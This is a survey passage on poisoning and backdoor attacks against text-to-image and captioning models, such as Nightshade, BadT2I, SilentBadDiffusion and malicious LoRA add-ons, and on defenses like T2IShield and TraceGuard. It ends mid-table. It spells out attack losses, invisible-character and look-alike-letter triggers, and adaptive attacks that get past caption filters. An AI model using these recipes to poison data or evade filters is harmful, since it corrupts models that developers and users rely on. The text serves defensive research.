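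In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) count concept poisoning among attacks that rely on impractical assumptions, such as the ability to manipulate massive public datasets. They are arguing for the importance of a different attack, on small add-on files that users share. Their objection is only partly fair, because a poisoner doesn't need access to the dataset and can just put pictures where crawlers will find them. It is harder to get enough pictures for one word, all aimed at the same anchor.

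*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct challenge to Nightshade, with a tool that finds and removes the poison. Anyone can download Nightshade and make examples with it, and LightShed learns from such examples what the pixel changes look like. It then detects the changes in other images and subtracts them to recover something close to the original. The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed identified Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy. A developer could use it to discard protected pictures, which is what the artists wanted, or to clean them and train on them anyway.

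The team's announcement, TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), says these tools offer "only a false sense of protection". Foerster told the University of Cambridge that the aim is to encourage better protection for artists, not to help scrapers. The result is weaker evidence about private attackers, because LightShed detects known techniques and has less to train on when someone writes their own version of the optimization and publishes no examples.

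Nightshade's legitimacy is also open to dispute. A poisoned picture affects a researcher who may lawfully download it as much as a company that ignored an opt-out. It also affects users who did no scraping, who may ask for a dog and get a cat. Artists can answer that they are free to alter their own pictures, and that developers who ask permission can get clean copies. But other people can use the method too, and on pictures they did not make. A company could use the same pixel changes to degrade a rival generator's images of a particular product.

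### False captions from automatic captioning

Nightshade alters the image that the generator's encoder receives and leaves the caption unchanged. Adversarial mislabeling, a 2025 attack, alters an image so that the developer's own software generates a false caption for it.

Developers of generators have largely stopped relying on alt text, which is often vague or wrong. As of 2025, every publicly documented generator since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had used captions written by a vision-language assistant. Nobody can read millions of captions. Merchant and colleagues, for example, checked their 19 million with a script that removed about 17,000 for not following the requested four-part format but would not have caught a false caption in the right format.

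Take a photo of a statue $x_r$ and a photo of a cat $x_t$. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathrm{Dist}\big(\phi(x_r+\delta),\,\phi(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\epsilon,$$

where φ is the image encoder of the captioning assistant. The assistant describes the altered statue as a cat, and the generator learns to draw statues when someone asks for cats. The limit ε was 16/255 per color value, twice what Shadowcast allowed. A person who sees the photo on the web, perhaps with honest alt text, has no reason for suspicion, but the training pair is ordinary dirty-label poison by the time it reaches the generator.

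The attack worked on all three open assistants tested, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. It produced the intended false caption for 71% to 73% of images from LAION-Aesthetics and 89% to 93% of images from a collection of detailed photographs. The rate was probably lower for LAION-Aesthetics because many of its images have flat backgrounds, which leave less room to hide the changes. Asking the assistant for a longer or more careful description made almost no difference.

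They then trained generators on the results, using only images that had received the false caption. An attack counted as successful when CLIP did not recognize the requested concept in the generated picture, so a spoiled picture counted as much as a statue. (Clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 "failed" 9% of the time by this measure.)

| Generator | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs per concept (25 concepts) | ASR |
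|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned | 12,500 | 25 (0.2%) | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned | 12,500 | 125 (1%) | 95% |
| SDXL, fine-tuned | 12,500 | 125 (1%) | 94% |
| FLUX, fine-tuned | 12,500 | 125 (1%) | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, from scratch | about 500,000 | 500 (0.1%) | 97% |

The 125 poisoned pairs for each of 25 concepts made up a quarter of the fine-tuning data, so general degradation may have contributed to these rates. Unaltered images with deliberately false captions worked about as well on the larger models (93% on SDXL and 100% on FLUX) and somewhat worse on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (85%). The generator's design hardly matters, which makes sense because the pairs are already corrupted before training begins.

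An attacker often won't know which assistant a developer uses. Images optimized for one assistant fooled others less than 1% of the time. Optimizing against eight public image encoders at once raised the rate to 73% on LLaVA and 81% on BLIP-3, neither of which the attacker had used, but only to 19% on CogVLM. The same method fooled Microsoft's commercial captioning service 42% of the time and Google's 45%. These tests used the four concept pairs that had been easiest to attack, so the average over all pairs is probably lower.

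The captioning services charge $0.60 and $1.50 per thousand captions, so an attacker can cheaply test images and publish only the ones that work. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 was fine-tuned on those images, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The researchers reported the problem to both companies, and Microsoft replied that the problem had no security impact.

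### Checking captions and cleaning images

Degrading each image slightly before captioning it takes little compute and may destroy the attacker's fine pixel changes. The generator still trains on the original image. This precaution worked well until the attackers accounted for it.

| Processing before captioning | False captions: basic / adaptive attack | ASR on Stable Diffusion 2.1: basic / adaptive attack |
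|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% / 89% | 4% / 94% |
| Blur | 11% / 42% | 9% / 76% |
| Added noise | 26% / 63% | 58% / 86% |

The basic attack gives a picture of a statue a new caption that says "cat", so the CLIP similarity between image and caption is low. A filter based on this similarity, set to discard 5% of clean pairs, removed every poisoned pair. Filters for picture quality and caption quality removed only 6% and 1% of the poisoned pairs, because the photos and captions were fine on their own.

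The adaptive attack adds both defenses to the optimization:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathrm{Dist}\big(\phi(\mathrm{JPEG}(x_r+\delta)),\,\phi(x_t)\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(x_r+\delta,\,C_t).$$

The first term encourages changes that survive compression. The second, weighted by α, raises the CLIP similarity between the altered statue and the cat caption $C_t$. The filter removed only 6% of the poison optimized this way. This test generously assumes that the attacker knows exactly which defenses the developer uses. But the images optimized against eight encoders were not built to evade any defense, and the filter still caught just 13% of them. After JPEG compression, 77% of their captions were still false.

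Using several captioners helps somewhat. When three assistants each wrote a caption and the developer chose among them with considerable randomness, 38% of the adaptive attack's images got false captions, and the success rate on the generator was 60%. Always picking the caption with the highest CLIP similarity raised the share of false captions to 99%, because the attacker had optimized for that score. A developer could also compare the new caption with the page's alt text, but an attacker who owns the page can write false alt text too.

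Diffusion purification was the strongest defense. It adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise along with most of the attacker's changes. The rate of false captions fell to 1.7%, even for the adaptive attack. However, purification also blurs clean images, and their captions got worse. Average CLIP similarity dropped from 0.31 to 0.24, and the usual cutoff of 0.2 would then discard over a quarter of the dataset. Purifying 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one older graphics card, so purifying billions would take an enormous amount of computing time.

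These caption checks do little against Nightshade, whose captions are already correct. A new caption for the altered dog photo would probably still say "dog", matching the original. Shan and colleagues also tried filtering by training loss and by image-text similarity, but neither stopped their attack. Defending against both attacks therefore requires checking how the generator's encoder represents the image, not only how a captioner or CLIP does.

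### Evidence from newer generators

The newest generator in any of these experiments is Stable Diffusion 3.5, from October 2024. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it to draw Donald Trump when the prompt asked for a joker. They then gave it preference training, which favors images that score highly with a second model trained on people's choices between pictures. The poison gradually lost its effect, presumably because the second model gives a picture of Trump a low score for that prompt.

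Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 generators released between 2023 and 2025. All five with public technical reports since August 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, used preference training. None of those from before May 2025 was reported to use it. Nightshade and adversarial mislabeling were tested on models without preference training, so their success rates may overstate how much these attacks would damage newer generators that have had it.

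The experiment favored the defense, though, because all the preference training used prompts about jokers. A developer who doesn't know which word is poisoned would spread the same effort over thousands of subjects. An attacker can also poison the preference data, as Duan and colleagues then showed with a backdoor. They could not tell from public information whether four of the generators they surveyed, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, had undergone preference training at all.

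## Backdoors, copied images and hidden logos in text-to-image models

Unlike Nightshade, which affects everyone who uses the poisoned word, a backdoor works only when someone puts the trigger in the prompt. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting suggest in *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) that an attacker could offer a tool that improves people's prompts and also adds the trigger. Attackers can also type the trigger themselves, for instance to get pornographic images past a filter that only checks prompts.

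### An invisible character as the trigger

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, present BadT2I. Its trigger is a zero-width space, an invisible character that the text encoder still processes. When the prompt contains the trigger, the model puts a fixed picture in the upper left corner, swaps one object for another, or changes the style.

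Despite the paper's title, this is a training-level attack, because the attacker chooses the loss. For the corner picture, the loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{patch}},t,c_{\text{trigger}})-\epsilon\|^2+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)\|^2.$$

The first term is the usual diffusion loss, computed on images with the corner picture and captions with the trigger. The second keeps the model's predictions for ordinary captions close to those of a frozen clean copy, $\hat\epsilon$. Both terms had equal weight.

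To turn dogs into cats, the attacker takes 250 captioned cat pictures, changes "cat" to "dog" in the captions and adds the trigger. The model then learns to predict the same noise for the altered caption as the clean copy predicts for the original. Because the model can already draw cats, it only has to learn to associate "dog" with them when the trigger is present. Training on another 250 pictures, these of dogs, ensures that prompts without the trigger still produce dogs. The style backdoor works similarly, but the attacker adds a phrase such as "black and white photo" to the clean copy's caption.

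Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 16 pairs per step and trained classifiers to judge the results.

| Backdoor | Training steps | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Corner picture (three versions) | 2,000 | 88.5% to 98.8% |
| Dog to cat | 8,000 | 65.8% |
| Motorbike to bicycle | 8,000 | 73.0% |
| Style (three versions) | 8,000 | 60.1% to 75.7% |

The quality of ordinary images hardly changed. The object backdoor also worked on a related word. A prompt with the trigger and "puppy" produced a kitten, although "puppy" was not in the training captions. Training on poisoned pairs with the ordinary loss also planted the corner picture, but it reproduced the picture less accurately and harmed clean images more.

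A trigger made of common words is harder to control. When Zhai and colleagues used "I love diffusion" as the trigger, the corner picture also appeared for prompts with only some of those words. They fixed this by training on partial triggers paired with normal images, much as *BackdoorVLM* did to make assistants require two triggers at once.

The corner picture still appeared after 10,000 further steps of fine-tuning on clean pairs. It disappeared quickly when the clean captions began with the trigger, but a defender would have to know the trigger and its position to use this defense.

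### A replaced text encoder

Struppek and colleagues replace the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an altered one and leave the image-making part unchanged. Their typical trigger is a look-alike letter, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of the Latin one. The victim downloads the altered encoder, so this too is a training-level attack.

The attacker starts with two copies of the clean encoder and trains only one of them, $\tilde E$, to minimize

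$$d\big(E(w),\tilde E(w)\big)+\beta\,d\big(E(y),\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big),$$

where E is the frozen copy, w an ordinary prompt, v ⊕ t a prompt with the trigger, y the attacker's hidden prompt, and d a distance between embeddings. The new encoder treats clean prompts as before and gives any triggered prompt the embedding of the hidden one. The generator then draws what that embedding describes. In a second version, the trigger only adds an attribute, such as a style, to the user's own prompt.

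This requires text but no images, and planting one backdoor took less than two minutes. The researchers judged success mainly by how similar the embeddings were. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later planted eight backdoors of this kind in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured success rates of 91% to 98% in *T2IShield*.

A new encoder can only redirect the generator to things it can already produce. To make a model reproduce a particular picture it has not been trained on, an attacker has to get the content of that picture into the training images.

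### A protected image in pieces

SilentBadDiffusion does this with data alone. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, imagine a copyright owner who wants to sue a developer. The developer has excluded the owner's picture from the training data, so the owner plants it there in pieces.

An assistant first divides the protected picture into about five elements and describes each in a short phrase. For each element, a language model writes several new captions that contain its phrase, and an image generator paints a matching new scene around the element. Every resulting image-caption pair is clean-label, and none of the images closely resembles the protected picture. During fine-tuning, the text-to-image model learns which phrase goes with which element. When a prompt lists all the phrases, it acts as the trigger, and the model puts the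 elements back together.

An output counts as a copy if its similarity to the protected picture exceeds 0.5 on SSCD, a program that detects copied images. This cutoff is debatable, because the researchers support it by citing a pair of images from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI that scored only 0.47, too low to count as a copy.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over 20 protected pictures and sorted by the share of poison.

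| Poisoned pairs (average) | Clean pairs | Poisoning rate | Outputs that copy the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.00% |

This attack's success depends on the proportion of training pairs that are poisoned rather than their number. It did almost as well with 36 poisoned pairs among 10,000 (0.36%) as with 118 among 30,000 (0.39%). This differs from the patch backdoors in CLIP, probably because the phrases in this trigger are made of ordinary words that also appear in clean captions.

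A success rate of 1.13% is poor for most attacks but may be enough for this one, because the owner can generate hundreds of images and needs only one copy as evidence. A court might not side with an owner who had supplied the pieces, however.

The attack worked better on later versions of Stable Diffusion. With 3,000 clean images and 10% poison (roughly 300 pairs), the share of copies rose from 18.14% for version 1.1 to 47.61% for version 1.4, then fell slightly to 45.47% for version 1.5. These versions differ mainly in how long they were trained, so the result is weak evidence for the paper's general claim that stronger models are easier to backdoor.

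Wang and colleagues used similarity scores, not human reviewers, to measure how conspicuous the poison was. In their Pokémon dataset, the poisoned image most similar to the protected picture scored 0.44 on average, while the most similar clean image scored 0.49. They acknowledge that the attacker must control the captions, which buying expired domains does not make possible.

### Logos that need no trigger

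*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a poisoning attack that needs no trigger. The attacker inserts a logo into many training images and leaves the captions unchanged. To predict the noise in such an image, the network has to reconstruct a logo that the caption doesn't mention, so it learns that pictures tend to contain one. It then adds the logo to whatever the user asks for, such as a backpack on a sunny hill.

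A logo pasted at random would look like a watermark in the training images and in the model's output. The researchers therefore fine-tuned SDXL to draw the logo and used it to lightly edit each picture to find a place where the logo fits. They then redrew only that area in the picture's style.

The experiments tested eight invented logos on SDXL, using two datasets that represent common kinds of fine-tuning. One has 3,000 varied images made with Midjourney, and the other has 78 tarot cards for learning a style. Each table cell gives the number of poisoned images and the share of generated images that contained the logo.

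| Poisoning rate | Midjourney images | Tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 750: 10.5% | about 20: 14.3% |
| 50% | 1,500: 25.6% | 39: 21.3% |
| 100% | 3,000: 45.0% | 78: 39.7% |

These rates come from an automatic logo detector. When people and GPT-4o checked images that the detector had counted as successes, they agreed with it 85% of the time. Poisoning all 3,000 images also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (27.6%) and FLUX (23.9%).

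The attack needs far more poisoned images than most backdoors, but poisoning 100% of the dataset is plausible here because the attacker uploads the whole dataset and waits for people to download it. An attacker who could poison only part of a dataset would do better with a trigger. Jang and colleagues added "4K, high quality", the kind of words many users type anyway, to the captions of the poisoned images. With this trigger, 150 poisoned images (5% of the dataset) made the model produce the logo 45.5% of the time, as often as 3,000 did without a trigger.

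To test whether people notice the logos, the researchers mixed 25 poisoned images with 25 untouched ones and showed them to participants one at a time. Participants knew that some images had been altered and decided whether each was fit for training. They rejected few of the poisoned images as manipulated but easily spotted logos pasted at random. GPT-4o rejected poisoned images about as often as untouched ones. The choice of images helped the attack, because the researchers favored visually busy pictures and dropped those where the logo looked unrealistic.

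A second model fine-tuned on the first model's output also drew the logo, so people who share their generated images may spread poisoned data without knowing it.

Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026), in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, hide a logo in a generated image by making it differ from the background by only a few color levels, too little for a person to see. If the user asks an editing model to add a related object, the model may draw the logo on that object. In a test with a hidden Mercedes-Benz logo, Gemini 2.5 Flash drew it in 45% of images when asked to add a car but in 4% when asked to add a bag. Across six logos, the attack succeeded 44.4% of the time when the attacker ran the image service and 32.2% when the attacker distributed a fine-tuned generator. Plain backgrounds preserve the hidden logo best, and regenerating the background stopped about nine in ten attacks.

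### Preferences, add-ons and crowded models

BadReward, the attack on preference data by Duan and colleagues, corrupts the reward model, which scores a generator's images during preference training. Each example in the data consists of a prompt p, a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$. The reward model r learns by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(p,x_w)-r(p,x_l)\big),$$

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The attacker submits pairs for human annotators to compare. One image looks like a good answer to the prompt but has, for the reward model's image encoder, the features of the attacker's target. The other image is simply worse, so honest annotators choose the poisoned one. The reward model then gives the target a slightly higher score whenever the trigger is in the prompt, and the generator's training amplifies this preference over many rounds. Some developers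 train directly on the preferences without a reward model, and the attack works there as well. The highest success rate on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was 96.88%. The clean-label version assumes that the attacker can contribute to the annotation process and knows which public encoder the developer uses.

Attackers can also hide backdoors in small add-on files, without tampering with anyone else's dataset. Users of sites such as Civitai share LoRA modules, which add a low-rank change BA to a weight matrix W, so that the model uses W + αBA. Chen and colleagues trained modules that work as advertised but also hide a second function. In one version, a general keyword triggers propaganda, and in the other, a secret key unlocks harmful images. The success rate was close to 100% on two sharing sites. Users often merge modules, but the rate stayed close to 100% even after more than five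 merges. The sites check preview images and descriptions but have no tools for finding malicious functions in the weights.

A model modified by several people in turn may collect several backdoors, and these can damage one another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, study backdoors that each redirect one concept to another, such as a stop sign to a speed limit sign. As the number of backdoors grows, the model implodes much as in Ding and colleagues' experiments, and earlier backdoors become unreliable. The paper's own attack method, Hydra, largely avoids this problem. It searches for rare trigger words that lie close to their target concept and have little effect on other concepts, then trains with extra losses that keep the triggers distinct. With 500 concept pairs and eight attackers who could change the model's weights directly, the success rate was about 95%.

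### Detecting a triggered prompt

T2IShield looks for a trigger in the cross-attention maps of the prompt's words. For an ordinary prompt, the maps for "dog" and "beach" have different shapes. A trigger that dictates the whole picture has to suppress the other words, and their maps come to resemble its own. The simpler of T2IShield's two tests measures how much the maps differ,

$$F=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|M^{(i)}-\bar M\|_F,$$

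where $M^{(i)}$ is the map of token i averaged over the denoising steps, $\bar M$ is the mean of all L maps, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A low F suggests a trigger. The other test feeds the covariance of the maps to a classifier trained on known attacks.

Wang and colleagues tested T2IShield on 3,000 triggered and 3,000 clean prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The simple test had an F1 score, which combines the share of triggers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, of 86.5%, and the classifier had 88.9%. These scores are averages over Rickrolling and Villan Diffusion, an attack that hides its backdoor in a LoRA module. Both tests take about a hundredth of a second. About a fifth of the classifier's alarms for Villan Diffusion were false when half the prompts contained a trigger. Triggers are rare in normal use, so most alarms would be false.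 The classifier also did worse on an unfamiliar attack, catching 67.6% of the Rickrolling prompts after training only on Villan Diffusion.

Once T2IShield flags a prompt, it can look for the trigger by generating an image from each half of the prompt and repeating this with the half that still produces the suspicious image. The search also helps rule out false alarms, but takes about 40 seconds per prompt.

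Newer attacks leave the words' maps looking more normal. The same research group therefore turned to how the maps change during denoising. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, track the token that marks the end of the prompt, which summarizes the whole text. In a clean prompt, attention moves from this token to the individual words as the picture takes shape. With a trigger, it moves more slowly. The basic score adds up, over a few denoising steps,

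$$\|M_{\text{end}}^{t+1}-M_{\text{end}}^{t}\|_F-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i\neq\text{end}}\|M_i^{t+1}-M_i^{t}\|_F,$$

and a low total suggests a trigger. A more elaborate version also models how the maps influence one another.

The average F1 across five attacks, including BadT2I and Rickrolling, was 79.49%, compared with 41.52% for the best earlier method. The average AUC, the chance that a triggered prompt is scored as more suspicious than a clean one, was 87.67%, up from 79.99%. The F1 is lower than T2IShield's original 88.9% because the newer test includes harder attacks.

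UFID, another detector, generates images from several variations of a prompt. If the images all look alike, a backdoor is probably determining the picture. This works for attacks that always produce the same image, but Wang and colleagues found that it fails on newer ones such as BadT2I, which may change only the animal or the style while the rest of the picture still varies with the prompt.

Defenders can screen or alter prompts instead of inspecting the model. A program can flag Cyrillic letters in an English prompt or delete invisible characters. Struppek and colleagues point out that scanning for foreign characters probably fails when the trigger is an emoji or an acronym. Random changes to letters and words can disable many kinds of triggers, but according to *Trigger without Trace* (2025), they also greatly reduce the quality of images from clean prompts.

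### Why hidden logos escape

All these methods look for a prompt that the model treats unusually, but Silent Branding has no such prompt. The logo can appear for any request, no word dominates the attention maps, and rewording the prompt doesn't remove a trigger because there isn't one. SilentBadDiffusion may be nearly as hard to detect this way, since each phrase in its trigger describes part of the picture.

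The repeated logo is easier to find, but only by comparing images. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o several training images at once, it often detected a shared logo that it had missed in the individual images. After finding the logo once, it kept finding it in later images. It still missed some poisoned images, and the researchers considered the method too expensive for whole datasets. Their own logo detector is cheaper but needs a reference picture of the logo, and a developer who doesn't suspect an attack won't have one.

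## Filtering poisoned pairs before training

A developer who removes the poisoned pairs before training doesn't have to search for a trigger afterwards. But the developer doesn't know whether anyone has attacked the dataset, what the attack is meant to do, or how many pairs are poisoned. Hash checks can't detect poison that was already online at the first download, so filtering has to rely on the content of the pairs.

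### Image-text similarity

Web data needs cleaning even when nobody has attacked it. *LAION-400M* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes a typical procedure. The curators dropped image files under 5 kilobytes and alt text under five characters, then removed duplicate combinations of URL and alt text. They also discarded every remaining pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the threshold for LAION-2B-en was 0.28, while DataComp kept the highest-scoring 30% of CommonPool, a cutoff of 0.281 with one CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one. *ReSpec* (2025) calls such thresholds common practice and notes that makers of video datasets apply them to single frames.

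This works well against poison whose captions do not fit their images. Li and colleagues tested it as a baseline for TraceGuard, their own filter from September 2026, using a lenient threshold that discarded about 5% of the clean pairs. The baseline removed 97.4% of the poison for a patch backdoor from a set of 100,000 CC3M pairs. But it removed none of Shadowcast's poison from a fine-tuning set for assistants, because those captions match their photos.

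A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because attackers can run the same check. *DataComp* used CLIP models that OpenAI has released, so anyone can score a pair with them and publish only pairs that pass. BadCLIP++ keeps most of the original caption partly for this reason, and the lenient filter caught 26.3% of its poisoned pairs. For the older BadCLIP, Li and colleagues report that filtering caught 97.7% in their main comparison but 2% in a separate test that discarded about as much clean data. They don't explain the difference.

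### Questions about the picture

Asking a vision-language assistant about an image can test its label more thoroughly than computing a single similarity score. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write questions for each label, such as whether the object in an image labeled "airplane" is designed for flying. InstructBLIP, an open assistant, then answers the questions and describes the image. VDC discards the image if fewer than half of the answers fit its label. A trigger patch makes little difference to this test, since a dog labeled "airplane" still doesn't look designed for flying with a patch in the corner of the image.

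On CIFAR-10, with 4,500 of 50,000 images poisoned (9%), VDC found 99.9% of the poisoned images on average across six trigger types and wrongly flagged 2.75% of the clean images. A classifier trained on the remaining images had an average attack success rate of 1.6%, compared with 98.0% without filtering.

However, web captions are much looser than CIFAR-10's one-word labels. When Li and colleagues ran VDC on pairs from CC3M, it still caught 98.4% of the patch backdoor's poison but also discarded 31% of the clean pairs. It caught 14% of Shadowcast's poison. Zhu and colleagues call the method unsuitable for clean-label attacks. A current assistant would presumably make fewer mistakes than InstructBLIP, but more accurate answers would not expose a clean-label caption, because the caption is true. VDC also takes a lot of compute. At the six questions per image used on CIFAR-10, a dataset of a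 billion pairs would require six billion answers.

### Poison in sparse neighborhoods

The 2025 detector by Huang and colleagues doesn't check whether the caption fits. It looks for images that are unusually far from other images in embedding space. The developer first trains a CLIP model on the suspect data. If the data contain a patch backdoor, this model learns it, and patched images move away from ordinary ones. The detector then finds the k nearest neighbors of each image q and computes the simplified local outlier factor,

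$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)},$$

where $NN_k(q)$ is the set of those neighbors and k-dist is the distance from an image to its own k-th nearest neighbor. A score near 1 means that q's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbors' surroundings. If q's 16th neighbor is at a distance of 0.6, and each of q's neighbors has its own 16th neighbor at 0.3, the score is 2. Dividing by the neighbors' distances protects unusual but harmless pictures to some extent. A photo of a rare insect may be far from everything else, but if its neighbors are also isolated, its score stays close to 1.

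Poisoned images have distant neighbors because the search covers only a random sample, in which poison is rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a sample of 2,000 pairs contains 0.2 poisoned ones on average, so a patched image is mostly compared with clean images that lie far away. In a search of the whole dataset, its nearest neighbors might well be other patched images, since the backdoor makes them resemble one another. A higher poisoning rate could cause the same problem in a sample. At 1.5%, the sample would contain 30 poisoned pairs on average, enough to supply all 16 neighbors and make the neighborhood look crowded.

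A second version, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), takes into account how quickly a neighborhood fills up with distance:

$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}.$$

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data occupy around o. If points are evenly spread, doubling the radius around o takes in four times as many points in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten. A distance ratio of 1.2 therefore means a density ratio of 1.4 in two dimensions and 6.2 in ten, so DAO scores the second case as much more suspicious.

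Huang and colleagues report highly accurate detection on poisoned versions of CC3M. Their triggers included a patch, a picture blended over the image, a wave pattern and a slight warp. The detector was weaker on clean-label poison when the image encoder was a vision transformer (ViT) instead of a ResNet-50. Clean-label poison is harder to find, probably because its images really show the target class, so training separates them less from similar clean images.

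The scan takes less than 15 minutes for all of CC3M on four Nvidia A100 graphics cards. That doesn't include training the first CLIP model, so the developer has to train twice. The developer also has to choose a cutoff. In their removal test, Huang and colleagues discarded the 10% of pairs with the highest scores. With 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million (0.01%), that cutoff removes about 1,000 clean pairs for every poisoned one.

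### A backdoor nobody planted

The detector also gave high scores to some pairs in the unmodified CC3M dataset. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the caption "The birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." They make up about 0.03% of the dataset, a larger share than patched images do in many deliberate attacks. The repetition was apparently an accident of web collection.

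In *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues then worked backwards from these pairs to a trigger, a pattern that pushes any image toward the cake caption. To test it, they put the pattern on every image in ImageNet's validation set and added the cake caption to the 1,000 usual labels. The share of images classified as the cake was about 92% for their own CLIP model and 99% for a public ResNet-50 model from the OpenCLIP project, trained on Conceptual 12M.

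These rates don't prove that the 798 pairs caused the weakness, because an optimized pattern can often fool a clean model too. A more direct test would be to train a model without the cake pictures and search for a trigger in the same way. Still, the finding shows that a filter's alarms are hard to interpret, because a group of pairs can look like an attack even when no attacker planted it.

Many other alarms in CC3M came from expired images that the server now replaces with a placeholder. One placeholder paired with many unrelated captions resembles targeted poisoning, except that the captions have no common subject.

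### Patterns across many pairs

TraceGuard starts from the fact that poisoned pairs have to work together. Each pair may look harmless, but a few hundred of them can change a large model only if they push its weights in a similar direction. Li and colleagues show what this requires with a single linear layer of the network. If $h_i$ is the layer's input for example i and $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss at its output, the weight gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ of two examples have the inner product

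$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle.$$

Two examples reinforce each other when they have similar representations and require similar changes to the output. An attacker who varies the poison to hide it may lose some of this reinforcement.

Nobody can compute these gradients before training, so TraceGuard looks for indirect signs, using the captions and the embeddings of a public CLIP model (ViT-B/32). One sign is neighbor support. In the direction from images to text, it is

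$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in N_x^k(i)}\langle e_y(y_i),e_y(y_j)\rangle,$$

where $N_x^k(i)$ contains the k = 10 images most similar to image i, and $e_y$ is the text embedding. Take a patched street scene with a caption about basketball. Its nearest images are other street scenes, whose captions mention cars and buildings, so its support is low. TraceGuard also computes support in the other direction, by finding similar captions and comparing their images.

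Neighbor disagreement measures how much the order matters when moving from a pair to one with a similar image and to one with a similar caption. For ordinary data, both orders tend to lead to the same region. If $P_x$ and $P_y$ are the matrices of probabilities for moving between neighbors by image and by text, the disagreement for pair i is the length of row i of $P_xP_y-P_yP_x$. This measure suits Shadowcast, whose altered Biden photos have features like those of Trump photos but captions like others about Biden. With a cutoff that would flag 5% of clean pairs, the measure alone caught 90% of Shadowcast's poison.

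Two more features concern short pieces of text. Text-span frequency is the share of the dataset that contains a caption's most common phrase. Text-span erasure gain is the largest rise in neighbor support from deleting one phrase. In BadCLIP++'s spliced caption "a dog running a photo of a banana on the sand", deleting "a photo of a banana" leaves a normal description of a dog, which is much closer to the captions of similar images. The last feature compares how close a pair's neighbors are in one medium with how close they are in the other.

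No single feature reliably identifies poisoned pairs. Text-span frequency caught all the poisoned pairs from Text-Guided Backdoor, an attack on image search triggered by a word, but the best feature for BadCLIP caught only 28%, again with 5% of clean pairs flagged. Harmless pairs can also have extreme values, for instance when a common phrase comes from a standard caption.

TraceGuard therefore turns the six features into five rankings and counts how many of them place each pair in their top 10%. It picks the ranking whose highest pairs most often rank highly elsewhere too, then decides how far down to cut. For each candidate share p of the dataset, let c be the average count among the top pairs minus the average count among the rest. TraceGuard chooses the p that maximizes

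$$p\,(c-2),$$

considering only shares where c is at least 1. The cut is then open to revision. If many of the selected pairs share a phrase that is rare in the rest of the data, TraceGuard can switch to removing every pair with that phrase, including pairs that ranked too low before. If there is no such phrase, it looks for a sudden drop in a feature's values near the top of a ranking.

For the poison selected by MP-Nav, this revision raised the share caught from 5.0% to 100% and lowered the share of clean pairs removed from 20.1% to 4.4%. In tests on five attacks, simply averaging the six features' rankings left attack success rates between 24% and 100% after training, while TraceGuard removed the same number of pairs and left rates of at most 3.2%.

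### Results on 19 attacks

Li and colleagues tested the filters on 19 attacks, including some on contrastive training, some on the fine-tuning of assistants and search models, and two on image encoders. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned examples removed, then the share of clean examples removed. The first four rows use 100,000 pairs from CC3M, of which roughly 0.2% (200 pairs) to 0.9% (900 pairs) are poisoned.

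| Attack | Image-text similarity | VDC | Outlier detector of Huang and colleagues | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
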